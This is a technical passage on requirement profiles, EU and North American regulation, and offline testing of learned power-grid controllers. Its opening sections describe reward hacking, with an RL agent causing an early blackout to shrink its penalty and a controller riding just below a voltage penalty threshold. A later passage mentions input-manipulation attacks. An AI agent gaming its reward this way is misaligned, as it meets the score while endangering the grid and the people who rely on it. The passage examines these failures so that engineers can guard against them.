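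*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that penalizing an agent for energy losses can teach it to crash the grid early. Suppose the agent loses one point at every step of a simulated day with 288 steps. If it keeps the grid running all day, it scores −288. If it causes a blackout at step 10, the simulation ends and it scores −10. The paper proposes a reward that stays mostly positive, so that the agent scores higher by keeping the grid running.

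A blackout is at least easy to notice. The invented voltage controller could go wrong more quietly. Suppose its developers reward it for low energy losses and penalise any voltage above 115.5 kV. For the same delivered power, a higher voltage means less current, and resistive losses fall with the square of the voltage. Raising the region from 110 to 115.4 kV therefore cuts them to

$$\left(\frac{110}{115.4}\right)^2 \approx 0.91$$

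of their former value, a saving of about 9 per cent. The controller learns to hold the whole region at 115.4 kV. It never pays a penalty, and its score is excellent. Then a large factory disconnects, the voltage rises by 1 kV, and the region is at 116.4 kV. Any experienced control-room operator would have left room for this, but nobody had written the rule down.

Writing the rule into the reward helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reward is a sum, and gains in one term can offset penalties in another. Suppose a voltage violation subtracts 100 points. A controller that saves 1 point in each of 287 steps and violates the voltage limit in the last one ends the day with 187 points. Another that saves half a point in all 288 steps without a violation ends with 144, so training favors the first. Under a specification with a separate limit on violations, the first controller would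 fail if it broke that limit, however much it saved.

Developers can raise the penalty or build constraints into the training. In *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for reinforcement learning in grid operation, agents trained under operational constraints performed poorly and still missed the safety thresholds. Training with a constraint therefore does not show that the finished controller obeys it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the reward, so someone must first decide what those metrics are.

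### A full profile for the invented controller

The table sets out a complete profile for the voltage controller. All the numbers are invented. The voltage limits are 5 per cent below and above 110 kV.

| Item | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose voltage set-points every five minutes, 288 times a day | Count the proposals over simulated days |
| Operating domain | Load of 200 to 900 MW, wind and solar output of 0 to 1,100 MW, at most one line out for maintenance | Draw scenarios from the whole domain, including its edges; outside it, the controller must propose nothing |
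| Safety metric | Every voltage stays between 104.5 and 115.5 kV, both now and after the loss of any single further element | Power-flow calculation for each proposal |
| Required level | Unsafe set-points in at most 1 of 1,000 independent test scenarios, at 95% confidence | Count unsafe proposals |
| Availability | A proposal in at least 98% of the scenarios for which safe set-points exist | Compare with a slow but thorough search program |
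| Benefit | Energy losses at least 2% below those of the present method | Run both methods on the same scenarios |
| Wear | At most 15 switching steps per transformer per day | Simulate full days of 288 proposals |
| Test data | Recorded and simulated grid states that the developers have never seen, in proportions fixed beforehand | A separate team holds the data |
| Physical model | Calculated voltages within 0.2 kV of measured ones | Compare with a year of records, then add 0.2 kV of error to every result |
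| Consequences | An unsafe set-point could damage equipment or disconnect generators, so every proposal passes a runtime check and then a control-room operator | Submit known unsafe set-points and see whether the check blocks them |
| Response time | An answer within 10 seconds of receiving the measurements | Time every scenario on the control-room computer; a late answer counts as none |
| Data quality | Measurements no older than 60 seconds, at least 98% of them present | Delay, remove and distort inputs |
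| Fallback | The last approved set-points stay in force, and staff return to the present method within five minutes | Unannounced drills |
| Approval and stopping | A control-room operator decides on each proposal, anyone on shift may switch the controller off, and only the head of grid operation may switch it on again | Drills and a review of the access rights |

The availability line is needed because a controller that never proposed anything would still pass the safety requirement. The wear line is another rule that experienced staff might not think to mention. Transformers adjust voltage by moving a mechanical switch between taps on a winding, and a controller that moved the switch 288 times a day would wear it out.

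"Independent" rules out the common shortcut of counting the 288 grid states of one day as 288 separate successes. These states share the same weather and much the same layout, so a controller that copes with one will probably cope with the next, and counting them separately would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. "At 95% confidence" means that a controller whose true rate is worse than 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of passing. Establishing this takes far more than 1,000 scenarios.

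The required level may look strict, but it isn't strict enough for a controller that acts alone. If live operation were as difficult as the test, a controller that only just met the requirement would produce an unsafe proposal about every three and a half days, since

$$\frac{1000}{288} \approx 3.5$$

That is about 105 a year. With a runtime check that blocks 99 of every 100, roughly one a year would reach the control-room operator, who might still reject it. With neither the check nor the operator, all 105 would reach the grid. The grid operator therefore can't choose a required level until it has decided how the controller's output will be used, and a profile written for advisory use doesn't apply to closed-loop operation.

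### States that nobody foresaw

One objection is that people can't write requirements for situations they haven't imagined. Large blackouts tend to come from unusual combinations of events, so the profile will omit some of the situations that matter most.

The grid operator only has to recognise that the grid has left the operating domain, even if nobody foresaw the situation, and the controller must then stop. If load in the invented region reaches 950 MW, the controller makes no proposal, whatever the cause. The task is then finite, because it consists of testing a bounded domain and monitoring its limits instead of foreseeing every possible situation.

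The reply works well for states that show up in the bounded quantities, but some states don't. For example, oscillations like those in the Iberian blackout would not show up in a domain defined by load, generation and line status. A manufacturer might also update the software in hundreds of solar inverters so that they react differently to the same set-point. Every measured value could then stay within its range while the grid behaved in a way no one had tested.

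Combinations of conditions cause a similar problem. A load of 880 MW, zero solar output and a line out for maintenance may each be within bounds, even though the test set never contained all three together. The grid operator can reduce this risk by requiring a live state to resemble a tested state as well as lie within each range. But it then has to define "resemble", and that definition could also be wrong.

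A controller that stops whenever the grid becomes unusual leaves control-room operators with their hardest problems at short notice, perhaps after months in which they have mostly approved its proposals. Narrowing the controller's domain makes it safer to test but less useful in an emergency. The objection is therefore a strong argument against giving a controller authority everywhere, but a much weaker one against writing a profile, because a controller without a profile would encounter the same unforeseen states with no instruction to stop.

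## What does the law require at each stage?

In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) will soon make parts of the requirement profile compulsory for some learned controllers. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its engineering duties apply to those it classes as high-risk. It is hard to tell whether a grid controller is high-risk, and the answer may change when the controller moves from advising to acting.

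### When grid software is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity. Software is therefore not high-risk just because it runs on a power grid.

Stiasny and colleagues (2025) complained that the EU AI Act left unclear whether every use of AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk. *Being Accountable is Smart* (Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues, 2024) had already identified a more specific problem in Recital 55, which describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A fire alarm fits this description because a data centre can run without one, but a grid needs voltage control to function as well as to stay safe. A supplier could therefore argue that its learned voltage controller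 isn't a safety component because the grid can't function without it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) partly closes this gap. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier determines the intended purpose, so it can avoid the purpose test by selling its product as an optimiser, but the failure test applies however it describes the product.

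How direct those consequences must be is still unsettled. Suppose a controller switches lines to reduce redispatch costs, and a bad action overloads a line and blacks out a town where someone depends on a ventilator at home. The Commission's draft guidance suggests that such a long chain of events might not count.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

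According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft treats a system in this category as high-risk only if the company deploying it has been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience. So the same controller could be high-risk at a large transmission company but not at a small municipal one. This makes some sense, since a failure at the large company would affect more people. But grid operators don't have to tell suppliers about their designation, so a supplier may not learn that its product must comply until a customer says so in the tender.

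The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples that are less helpful than they should be, because a supplier of anomaly detection could in good faith classify its product as high-risk or not. An AI system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or grid stability, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. A tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage also isn't high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself. A forecast of grid imbalances isn't high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that an error in it could affect grid stability.

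None of the electricity examples is a controller that acts on the grid. The closest example is from road traffic, where the Commission treats AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not a platform that analyses traffic without triggering any changes. By analogy, closed-loop operation would usually be high-risk and advisory operation often would not, though the anomaly example leaves some doubt about advice on critical functions.

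The legal class could therefore change when the system moves to closed-loop operation, even if the model stays frozen. A grid operator that hopes to reach that stage should start keeping the records required for a high-risk system from the beginning, because reconstructing where the training data came from would be much harder years later.

The change could also make the grid operator legally responsible for the product. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. The European Parliament and Council now require the original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for tests. This duty does not apply if the original provider has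 clearly prohibited anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of advisory tools have a reason to include such a clause, so grid operators should settle the matter before they buy.

### When the duties begin

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

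The European Parliament and Council justify the delay mainly by pointing to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU businesses were also among those lobbying for a two-year pause. The delay for Annex III uses is 16 months.

High-risk systems in service before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit was lawfully in service in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. This is convenient for suppliers, but it discourages operators from correcting flaws they find in operation, which staged deployment depends on. A grid operator that redesigns a flawed controller in 2028 takes on all the duties it could have avoided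 by leaving the flaw in place.

A lighter duty already applies to AI in every risk class, including purely advisory controllers. Under the amended Article 4, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### The duties in order

For a high-risk controller, the main duties match the stages fairly well.

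| Stage | Article | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks; set metrics and probability thresholds before testing |
| Offline development | 10, 11, 12 | Use data that meet quality criteria, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs |
| Check before use | 15, 43 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; assess conformity with the Act |
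| Trial on the live grid | 60 | Follow a plan for testing in real-world conditions |
| Supervised operation | 14, 26 | Let trained people understand, override and stop the system |
| After any change or failure | 43, 72, 73 | Monitor performance, report serious incidents, reassess after a substantial modification |

Most of these duties fall on the provider. The grid operator is normally the "deployer" and has fewer duties, which include assigning competent staff to oversee the system. A grid operator that trains a controller for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

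Article 9 comes closest to the requirement profile because it obliges the provider to define metrics and thresholds in advance. It doesn't supply any, so the provider has to choose and justify them.

The data rules in Article 10 are easier to apply to imitation learning than to reinforcement learning, because they concern data sets for training, validation and testing, whereas reinforcement learning depends largely on a simulator. A careful provider would document the simulator as thoroughly as the data. Stiasny and colleagues object that the Act defines technical documentation so loosely that the duty to provide it is hard to fulfil.

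The check before use has a larger weakness, which is that the provider of a grid controller assesses its own product. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Parliament and Council. The VDE process leaves open who signs off the model check, and the Act therefore doesn't fill that gap. A grid operator that wants an independent examiner has to require one in the contract.

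Article 60 lets providers test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before it goes into service, alone or with a future deployer. They need a testing plan and the national authority's approval. A test may last six months, with one possible extension of another six, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Shadow and advisory operation meet that last condition easily, but closed-loop operation meets it less easily because staff can close a breaker again within seconds but can't undo an outage that its opening has already caused. The time limit also matters, because a six-month test that starts in April misses most of the winter.

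Providers can also test in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment in which they agree a plan with the authority. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, on its own or jointly with others.

Once the controller is in service, the Act requires effective human oversight but doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it doesn't prohibit closed-loop operation. Stiasny and colleagues want qualified staff to keep the final decision, which is more than the law requires.

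The provider must also keep a monitoring system and a monitoring plan. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan and will instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties apply.

Providers generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends after 16 hours may or may not count as irreversible. A company shouldn't have to debate this while restoring supply, so its procedures should assume the two-day deadline applies.

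A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider described them in advance and included them in the original assessment. A frozen model does not continue to learn, so the cautious course is to treat any retrained version as a new model.

### What functional-safety standards add

The Act contains no failure rates. Engineers who need them usually use IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. They start from a hazard, work out how much the risk has to fall, and assign the protective function one of four safety integrity levels. Each level has a maximum failure rate, and higher levels also require stricter development methods.

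The failure rates suit hardware that breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard treats its faults as design errors and tries to prevent them through methods such as reviews, traceable requirements and systematic tests. These methods fit a neural network badly, as the V-model does, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular lines of code. Even complete documentation of the training program would reveal little about how the trained network behaves in an unusual grid state.

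According to Volkova and colleagues, IEC 61508 discourages AI only for particular applications within safety-related functions. They think some researchers have misread it as advising against any AI in critical infrastructure. The relevant entry in the 2010 edition concerns the use of AI to correct faults. Its drafters were not thinking of deep reinforcement learning, so the entry is weak evidence for or against using modern controllers. Volkova and colleagues also mention an attempt to adapt safety integrity levels to AI, which they call valid but too abstract.

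ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also considers how the AI is used, since a network that directly performs a safety function needs much stronger evidence than one kept separate from that function. Technical reports offer guidance and contain no requirements, so nobody can certify a controller against this one.

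The practical solution is often to keep the safety function separate from the learned controller. Conventional relays and a runtime check protect the grid, and the learned controller chooses only among actions that they allow. Engineers can then apply IEC 61508 to the components it suits. This arrangement may also help keep the controller out of the AI Act's high-risk class, because the European Commission excludes a demand-forecasting system from that class on the grounds that other systems handle the core safety functions. But if the runtime check can't detect oscillations, a controller that causes them is still part of the safety problem, even if the system diagram shows the safety function as separate.

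### The North American approach

NERC's reliability standards regulate what grid operators must do and mostly don't specify which software they use. Standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to ensure that somebody assesses real-time conditions at least every 30 minutes. PER-003 requires certified staff in the control-room positions that perform reliability tasks. A company may use a learned controller to help with this work, but the company remains responsible if the work goes wrong.

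Changes to control systems fall under CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard. For the more important systems, companies must record the installed software, authorise changes to it and verify afterwards that the security controls still work. For the highest-impact systems, they must also test changes before making them on the live system. These tests cover security, such as passwords and network ports, so a retrained controller could pass them and still choose worse switching actions than its predecessor.

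This approach already applies, and it avoids the European argument about what counts as AI. But none of these three standards requires anyone to measure the quality of a controller's decisions before the controller goes live. A North American grid operator needs a requirement profile at least as much as a European one does.

### Too much regulation or too little?

Stiasny and colleagues warn of over-regulation. They think the Act's definition of an AI system, which follows one from the OECD, has no real boundary and so covers a large part of European software, including products with no novel AI methods. Companies then have to extend their compliance work to all of this software. The task force would prefer a technical definition and wants to discuss workable rules directly with regulators. The 2026 amendment didn't change the definition.

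This criticism of the drafting is fair, but the burden is probably smaller than it sounds. According to the task force's summary, the Act leaves minimal-risk software unregulated, so a wide definition has little effect on products that are clearly harmless. The burden comes from deciding which products are harmless, and the Commission's examples don't make that easy for grid software.

Volkova and colleagues think the Act regulates too little where it matters. Grid services work on very different time scales. A forecast leaves staff time to react, while a controller that limits a fault may have to act before anyone can intervene. The Act applies the same rules to both if they are high-risk and few rules if they are not. Volkova and colleagues propose a delegated act, a supplementary law made by the Commission, that would supervise AI in smart grids from planning to operation and measure the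 risks at each phase.

Part of the paper's argument is out of date because it was written before the amendment. Under Article 6, a system now explicitly qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. That should cover many of the voltage and frequency controllers the paper raised concerns about. Its more general point still holds, because the Act doesn't specify which outages a provider must simulate or how close a controller may run the grid to its voltage limit.

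A delegated act may be the wrong instrument, though. The Commission's powers to adopt such acts, listed in Article 97, mostly concern matters like the list of high-risk uses, documentation and assessment procedures. None is an obvious basis for technical rules on grid control. A harmonised European standard would be better. It could specify test scenarios and N-1 checks, and a provider that followed it would be legally presumed to have met the duties it covers.

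Such a standard should suit both the VDE task force, which wants verifiable requirements, and Volkova and colleagues, who want requirements specific to the grid. Nobody has written it yet, but the test criteria that the new VDE committee plans would be a reasonable starting point.

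## How is a controller built and tested offline?

Once the grid operator has settled the requirement profile, the developers can start work. They need data and a simulator before they can train the controller. By the end, they should have one frozen model and a set of test scenarios that played no part in building it.

### Collecting and cleaning data

Control centres store years of line flows, voltages and switch positions, along with logs of what the staff did. These records contain errors. A broken meter may repeat the same value for hours, or a switch may be recorded as open while current flows through it. Engineers can find many of these errors by comparing the power flowing into a substation with the power flowing out, since the two have to be equal. If three lines bring in 75 MW and the only customer there takes 60 MW, at least one measurement is wrong.

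Developers should not delete every strange value from the historical records, because some come from the rare grid states that a controller most needs to be trained on. Live measurements will be imperfect too, so developers should clean them with the same program they use on the historical records. Otherwise, the controller will receive inputs in operation that are unlike any in its training.

Researchers outside a grid operator often can't get real records, because power grids are critical infrastructure. Fraunhofer FIT's *AI for Secure and Sovereign Energy Systems* describes one response, generating realistic synthetic data. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, did this for four test grids. For each grid, they generated 40,000 demand scenarios for training, 10,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. They set every load between 60 and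 100 per cent of its nominal value and made the loads tend to rise and fall together. If the loads had varied independently, their changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the data would have contained few grid-wide peaks. Because no load exceeds its nominal value, even a perfect test score would provide no evidence about how the neural network performs under higher loads, such as those on an exceptional winter evening.

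### Building the simulator

Much of the research on switching actions uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. It advances in five-minute steps. At each step it reads the loads and the available generation from a prepared time series, applies the controller's action and calculates the resulting power flow. It also limits how fast power stations can change their output and keeps a line that has just been disconnected out of service for a while. In *RL2Grid*, a benchmark built on Grid2Op, the simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. The episode ends when the grid can't meet demand or breaks into separate parts.

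Developers also build their own knowledge of grid operation into the training. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), including two co-authors from TenneT, had the program reconnect lines automatically. Between 3 and 6 in the morning, when demand is low, it also returned the substations to their standard layout if a simulation predicted that every line would stay below 90 per cent of its capacity. They also cut the four-week scenarios into two-day pieces, because a program that blacks out the grid on the first day early in training would otherwise get no practice on the third week.

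These choices speed up training, but they also affect how the controller behaves. If the control room doesn't reset the layout at night, the controller will start each morning from states that were rare in training.

### Pre-training on past decisions

Reinforcement learning from scratch begins with random actions, which is slow and often unstable. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources*, borrowed a remedy from large language models, which is to imitate first and improve afterwards. Their controller runs a simulated microgrid (a small local network) with solar panels, wind turbines, diesel generators and batteries. It first learns to reproduce past decisions by minimising

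$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu(s;\theta) - a\right)^2\right]$$

where $s$ is a recorded state, $a$ the action that a person or an optimisation program chose in it, and $\mu(s;\theta)$ the network's own choice with parameters $\theta$.

A small squared error does not guarantee a good decision. Suppose that in one kind of situation, half the records show a battery charging at 10 MW, half show it discharging at 10 MW, and either would have worked. The choice with the smallest average squared error is 0 MW, which appears in none of those records and may be useless.

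Deng and colleagues therefore continue with reinforcement learning, first in a simulator and then in the real environment. They report that the combined method beat all the alternatives they tested, even when the past decisions were of low quality. However, the last step conflicts with the VDE process, which freezes the model after its tests. A grid operator can adopt only the first two steps.

### Reinforcement learning with constraints

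A fixed penalty for breaking a limit may be too small to deter the controller, or so large that it learns to do nothing. Lagrangian relaxation adjusts the penalty during training. With a single limit, the training program maximises

$$J - \lambda\,(C - \tau)$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $C$ the expected number of violations in an episode, $\tau$ the permitted number, and $\lambda$ the price of one violation. If the controller causes 30 overloads a month and the limit is 10, the program keeps raising $\lambda$ until overloads cost more than they earn. If the controller stays under the limit, $\lambda$ falls towards zero.

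$C$ is an average, so a controller that causes no overloads for nine months and 100 in the tenth still meets a limit of 10 a month. Su and colleagues class this method among those that encourage a controller to respect a limit but can't guarantee it. They consider projection and shielding stronger. Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and shielding blocks it. But both rely on a model to identify safe actions, and Su and colleagues warn that a controller that satisfies a constraint in theory may still violate it on a real grid because the model differs from the grid.

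*RL2Grid* used Lagrangian relaxation to train constrained agents on a grid with only 14 buses (the nodes of a grid model). These agents missed their safety thresholds and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without constraints. The paper suggests that the constraints may have made the whole task too hard to learn, but the experiment covered only one algorithm on one grid.

Another approach is to remove dangerous actions before training starts. De Mol and colleagues kept only switching actions after which the loss of any single line would not automatically black out the grid. On the 14-bus grid, this reduced the list from 178 actions to 73, and the number of possible layouts from about 390 billion to 330,000. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested a similar restriction and found that its controller did better with more actions to choose from,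 since only a few actions may relieve a badly congested grid. But its score measured how long the grid survived and gave no credit for N-1 security, so a grid operator that requires N-1 security would have to repeat the comparison with a test that measures it.

Zetto and colleagues also compared rewards. A simple reward for keeping the grid running worked best, with an average peak of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps, while one that combined several objectives reached only 4,484. The simple reward is useful for training, but it leaves out cost and wear on the switches, so the requirement profile still has to cover both.

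### Choosing a version and keeping the final test apart

Training produces many versions of a controller, and the developers use the validation scenarios to choose one. The chosen version's score on those scenarios then overstates its performance. Suppose 20 versions would each survive 90 per cent of all possible scenarios, and the developers test each on 100 scenarios. Chance typically moves a score by about 3 percentage points in either direction. If the versions fail independently of one another, the best score will typically be about 95 per cent, but the version that achieved it will still average 90 per cent on new scenarios.

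Developers who look at the final test, fix a problem and test again are repeating this mistake, even if each repair is sensible. In *Closing the Loop*, Stiasny and colleagues deliberately feed the results of performance assessments back into training to teach a model how close a planned North Sea wind hub is to instability after the loss of any one element. This is a good way to develop a model, but scenarios whose results influence training become development data, so the final test needs new ones.

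The new scenarios should be whole weeks or seasons. If the developers randomly split individual five-minute steps between the training and test sets, the test set will contain states like the one at 14:05 when those at 14:00 and 14:10 are in the training set. The controller can then do well on the test by memorizing the training data.

The final test needs its own grid model too. If the training model overstates a line's capacity by 10 per cent, the controller will learn to load that line heavily, and a test with the same model will wrongly show that this is safe. A separate team working from a different source, such as the grid operator's planning model, is much more likely to find the error.

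Freezing a controller must cover everything that influences its actions, including the rules around the neural network. In the standard set-up of Zetto and colleagues, the controller acts only when a line reaches 98 per cent of its capacity, and it may run up to 250 simulations before each decision. If the threshold were 95 per cent, the same network would act earlier and in different states. If the search stops after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of simulations, a faster computer could change the action.

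### Replaying historical days

The most natural test is to feed the frozen controller measurements from a real day and see what it would have done. This shows whether it can handle real data, including gaps and errors, and whether experienced staff find its proposals sensible.

Replaying recorded grid data can't show what the controller's proposals would have achieved. Suppose a line was heading for an overload at 14:00 and a control-room operator opened a coupler to relieve it. The record for 14:05 shows no overload, so a controller that did nothing at 14:00 looks fine from then on because it benefits from the operator's action. Replay can also undervalue a controller that proposes a better action at 14:00, because the rest of the record still shows the grid as it was after the operator's action.

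Testers can solve part of this problem by working out what load and generation would have been without the staff's interventions, and simulating the day from those values. Redispatch makes this harder because a power station's recorded output already includes the effects of any orders it received. The result is also partly a simulation, so it has the same weaknesses as other simulations.

### Simulated episodes and the contests

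In a simulated episode, the controller's actions change what happens next, and testers can run thousands of episodes. The "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests made this the standard test. The first contest, in 2019, used a 14-bus grid. One of its winning entries acted only when line loading passed a warning level, and later contestants copied this rule. Programs that used no reinforcement learning finished in the top three several times.

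The company enliteAI won in 2022 with a controller based on AlphaZero, the program known for chess and Go. The controller uses tree search to try out sequences of actions in the simulator, focusing on the promising ones. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* that, on a 118-bus grid, combining the controller with a redispatch program gave a survival rate of 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for redispatch alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60 per cent.

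They then tried it as a planning tool on 246 congested days from held-out scenarios, with the simulated attacks on lines switched off. Redispatch alone left 0.68 per cent of the original congestion. An even mix of switching and redispatch left 0.39 per cent and needed about a fifth as much redispatch. Switching alone left 5.2 per cent. The result supports using the two measures together, although the days came from an imagined 2050.

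Since the contests ended in 2023, research has gone in two directions. One is closer study of small grids. Zetto and colleagues rebuilt the AlphaZero approach for the 14-bus grid, using 1,004 scenarios of 28 days each. With no control actions, the grid kept running for an average of 10.5 per cent of the period. A strong controller without tree search reached 91.8 per cent, and their best version with tree search reached 98.4 per cent. They describe the 14-bus benchmark as effectively solved.

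This is probably too generous. The scores are peaks from training runs, so they are likely to be biased upward, as the best of many results usually is. The text also describes the 101 scenarios used for scoring as held out, while a table caption calls them training scenarios. And with an average survival of 98.4 per cent, the grid can fail in more than 1.6 per cent of scenarios. If 97 of 100 simulated months end safely and three end in a blackout halfway through, the average is 98.5 per cent, even though there is a blackout about every three years.

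*RL2Grid* aims to standardise the comparison across larger grids with 39 tasks, each covering about a month. Contest entries had been hard to compare because they used different inputs and lists of actions. The researchers trained three common algorithms, first alone and then with a simple rule that either left a safe grid untouched or returned it to its standard layout. The table gives the best average survival at the easiest level, where the agents could choose among 50 switching actions.

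| Grid | Algorithm alone | With a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 buses, unplanned outages | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, planned maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 buses, unplanned outages and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The rule helped more than the choice of algorithm on most of these grids, but no combination of the two worked well on grids with more than 14 buses. The researchers limited training to 48 hours and used basic algorithms without tree search, so the table doesn't show the best possible results on large grids. But it does show that a score of 0.99 on 14 buses is a poor guide to performance on 118. Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of buses.

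### Rare outages and wrong inputs

An average over ordinary months reflects few emergencies, so testers have to create them. Grid2Op does this with an "opponent" that disconnects lines. In the 14-bus tests of de Mol and colleagues, the opponent chose from only four of the grid's 20 lines. It kept each chosen line out for four hours, then waited before the next disconnection.

*RL2Grid* recommends either testing every single-line outage or building an opponent that searches for a particular controller's weaknesses, instead of drawing outages at random. Testing every single-line outage is feasible. The paper's largest grid has 186 lines, which means 186 power-flow calculations for each state and about 1.5 million for a simulated month. Testing every pair of lines takes far more computation, with 17,205 calculations for each state and about 139 million for a month. Testers would have to select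 the pairs that could plausibly fail together, such as two circuits on the same towers.

Forecasts can be wrong as well. Fuxjäger and colleagues took switching plans made for one wind forecast and tested them in four scenarios where wind output differed from it. Output was 10 per cent higher everywhere in one scenario and 10 per cent lower everywhere in another. In the other two, it was 25 per cent higher in one half of the grid and 25 per cent lower in the other. More than 75 per cent of the switching actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made the overloads far worse than doing nothing would have. It is therefore worth testing each proposed action in several possible futures and rejecting those that depend on the forecast being right.

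An attacker may also manipulate the measurements. In 2021 experiments, Chen and colleagues misled a voltage controller by changing its inputs by up to 5 per cent. They assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the grid model or the controller's parameters, so keeping the model secret is not enough protection. They point out that such an attack also represents the worst possible measurement noise, so the test is useful even to a grid operator that expects no attack.

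If testers find a small change that causes a dangerous action, they have proved that the controller has a weakness. Finding none doesn't prove that the controller is robust, because the search may have been poor. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) likewise notes that testing gives no formal guarantee, but that heuristic searches can find rare scenarios that lead to critical violations.

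### Unseen topologies

A controller that changes the grid's layout will eventually produce one that was not in its training data. A 14-bus grid has 390 billion possible layouts, which is too many to test. Testers can instead withhold a whole family of layouts from training, such as every layout in which a particular coupler is open, and then test only on that family. Withholding layouts at random would make the test too easy, because most of them would differ from a training example by a single switch.

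*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes a related method for a neural network that assesses stability but does not control anything. The researchers check the network on one set of grid structures and then validate it on others. They use formal proof for small grids and sampling for medium-sized ones, because proof requires too much computation as grids grow. They argue that success on enough small and medium-sized grids makes the network almost certain to be valid on the medium-sized ones, though a pattern that holds on every sampled grid can still fail on another.

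A new substation is a harder test than a new switch position. Many neural networks take a fixed list of inputs, so they can't accept the new substation's measurements. Such a network must be retrained and then repeat the entire final test. Graph neural networks, which work on nodes and connections instead of a fixed list, may reduce this problem, but a controller that accepts a new substation as input won't necessarily handle it well.

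### Hardware in the loop

All the tests so far can run on an ordinary computer. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers install the controller on the equipment it will use in operation and connect that equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. The simulator sends measurements to the controller over real communication links, and the controller sends commands back over the same links. Engineers can unplug a cable, delay a message or restart a server at a bad moment.

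This is the best offline test of response times, data formats and the switch to the fallback. These often cause trouble, and Fraunhofer FIT says that integrating new tools into the classical software of control rooms is extremely difficult. A sign error in an interface could turn a good decision to lower the voltage into a command to raise it, and testing the neural network alone would not find the error.

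Hardware tests are slow, however, because they run in real time. Running 1,000 one-hour scenarios would take about 42 days without a break, so engineers test a few selected cases on hardware and use faster simulations to estimate how often the controller makes bad decisions. Hardware tests also still use a model of the grid, and if that model has a wrong line capacity, they will give the same false reassurance as any other test with that error.

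### Proving a limit

Formal verification aims to prove that a neural network stays within a limit for every input in a given range, whereas each test described so far covers only a finite number of cases.

Take a very small network that sets a voltage. Its input is the load $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has two neurons,

$$a = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad b = \max(0,\, 1 - 2x)$$

and its output is

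$$V = 1.00 + 0.04a + 0.03b$$

where 1.00 means the nominal voltage. The limit is 1.05, which on a 110 kV grid is 115.5 kV.

The quickest method, interval bounds, considers each neuron separately. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can $b$. If both were 1 at once, the voltage would be

$$1.00 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 1.07$$

This is above the limit, so the method can't prove that the network is safe. It hasn't shown that the network is unsafe either, because no load actually produces 1.07.

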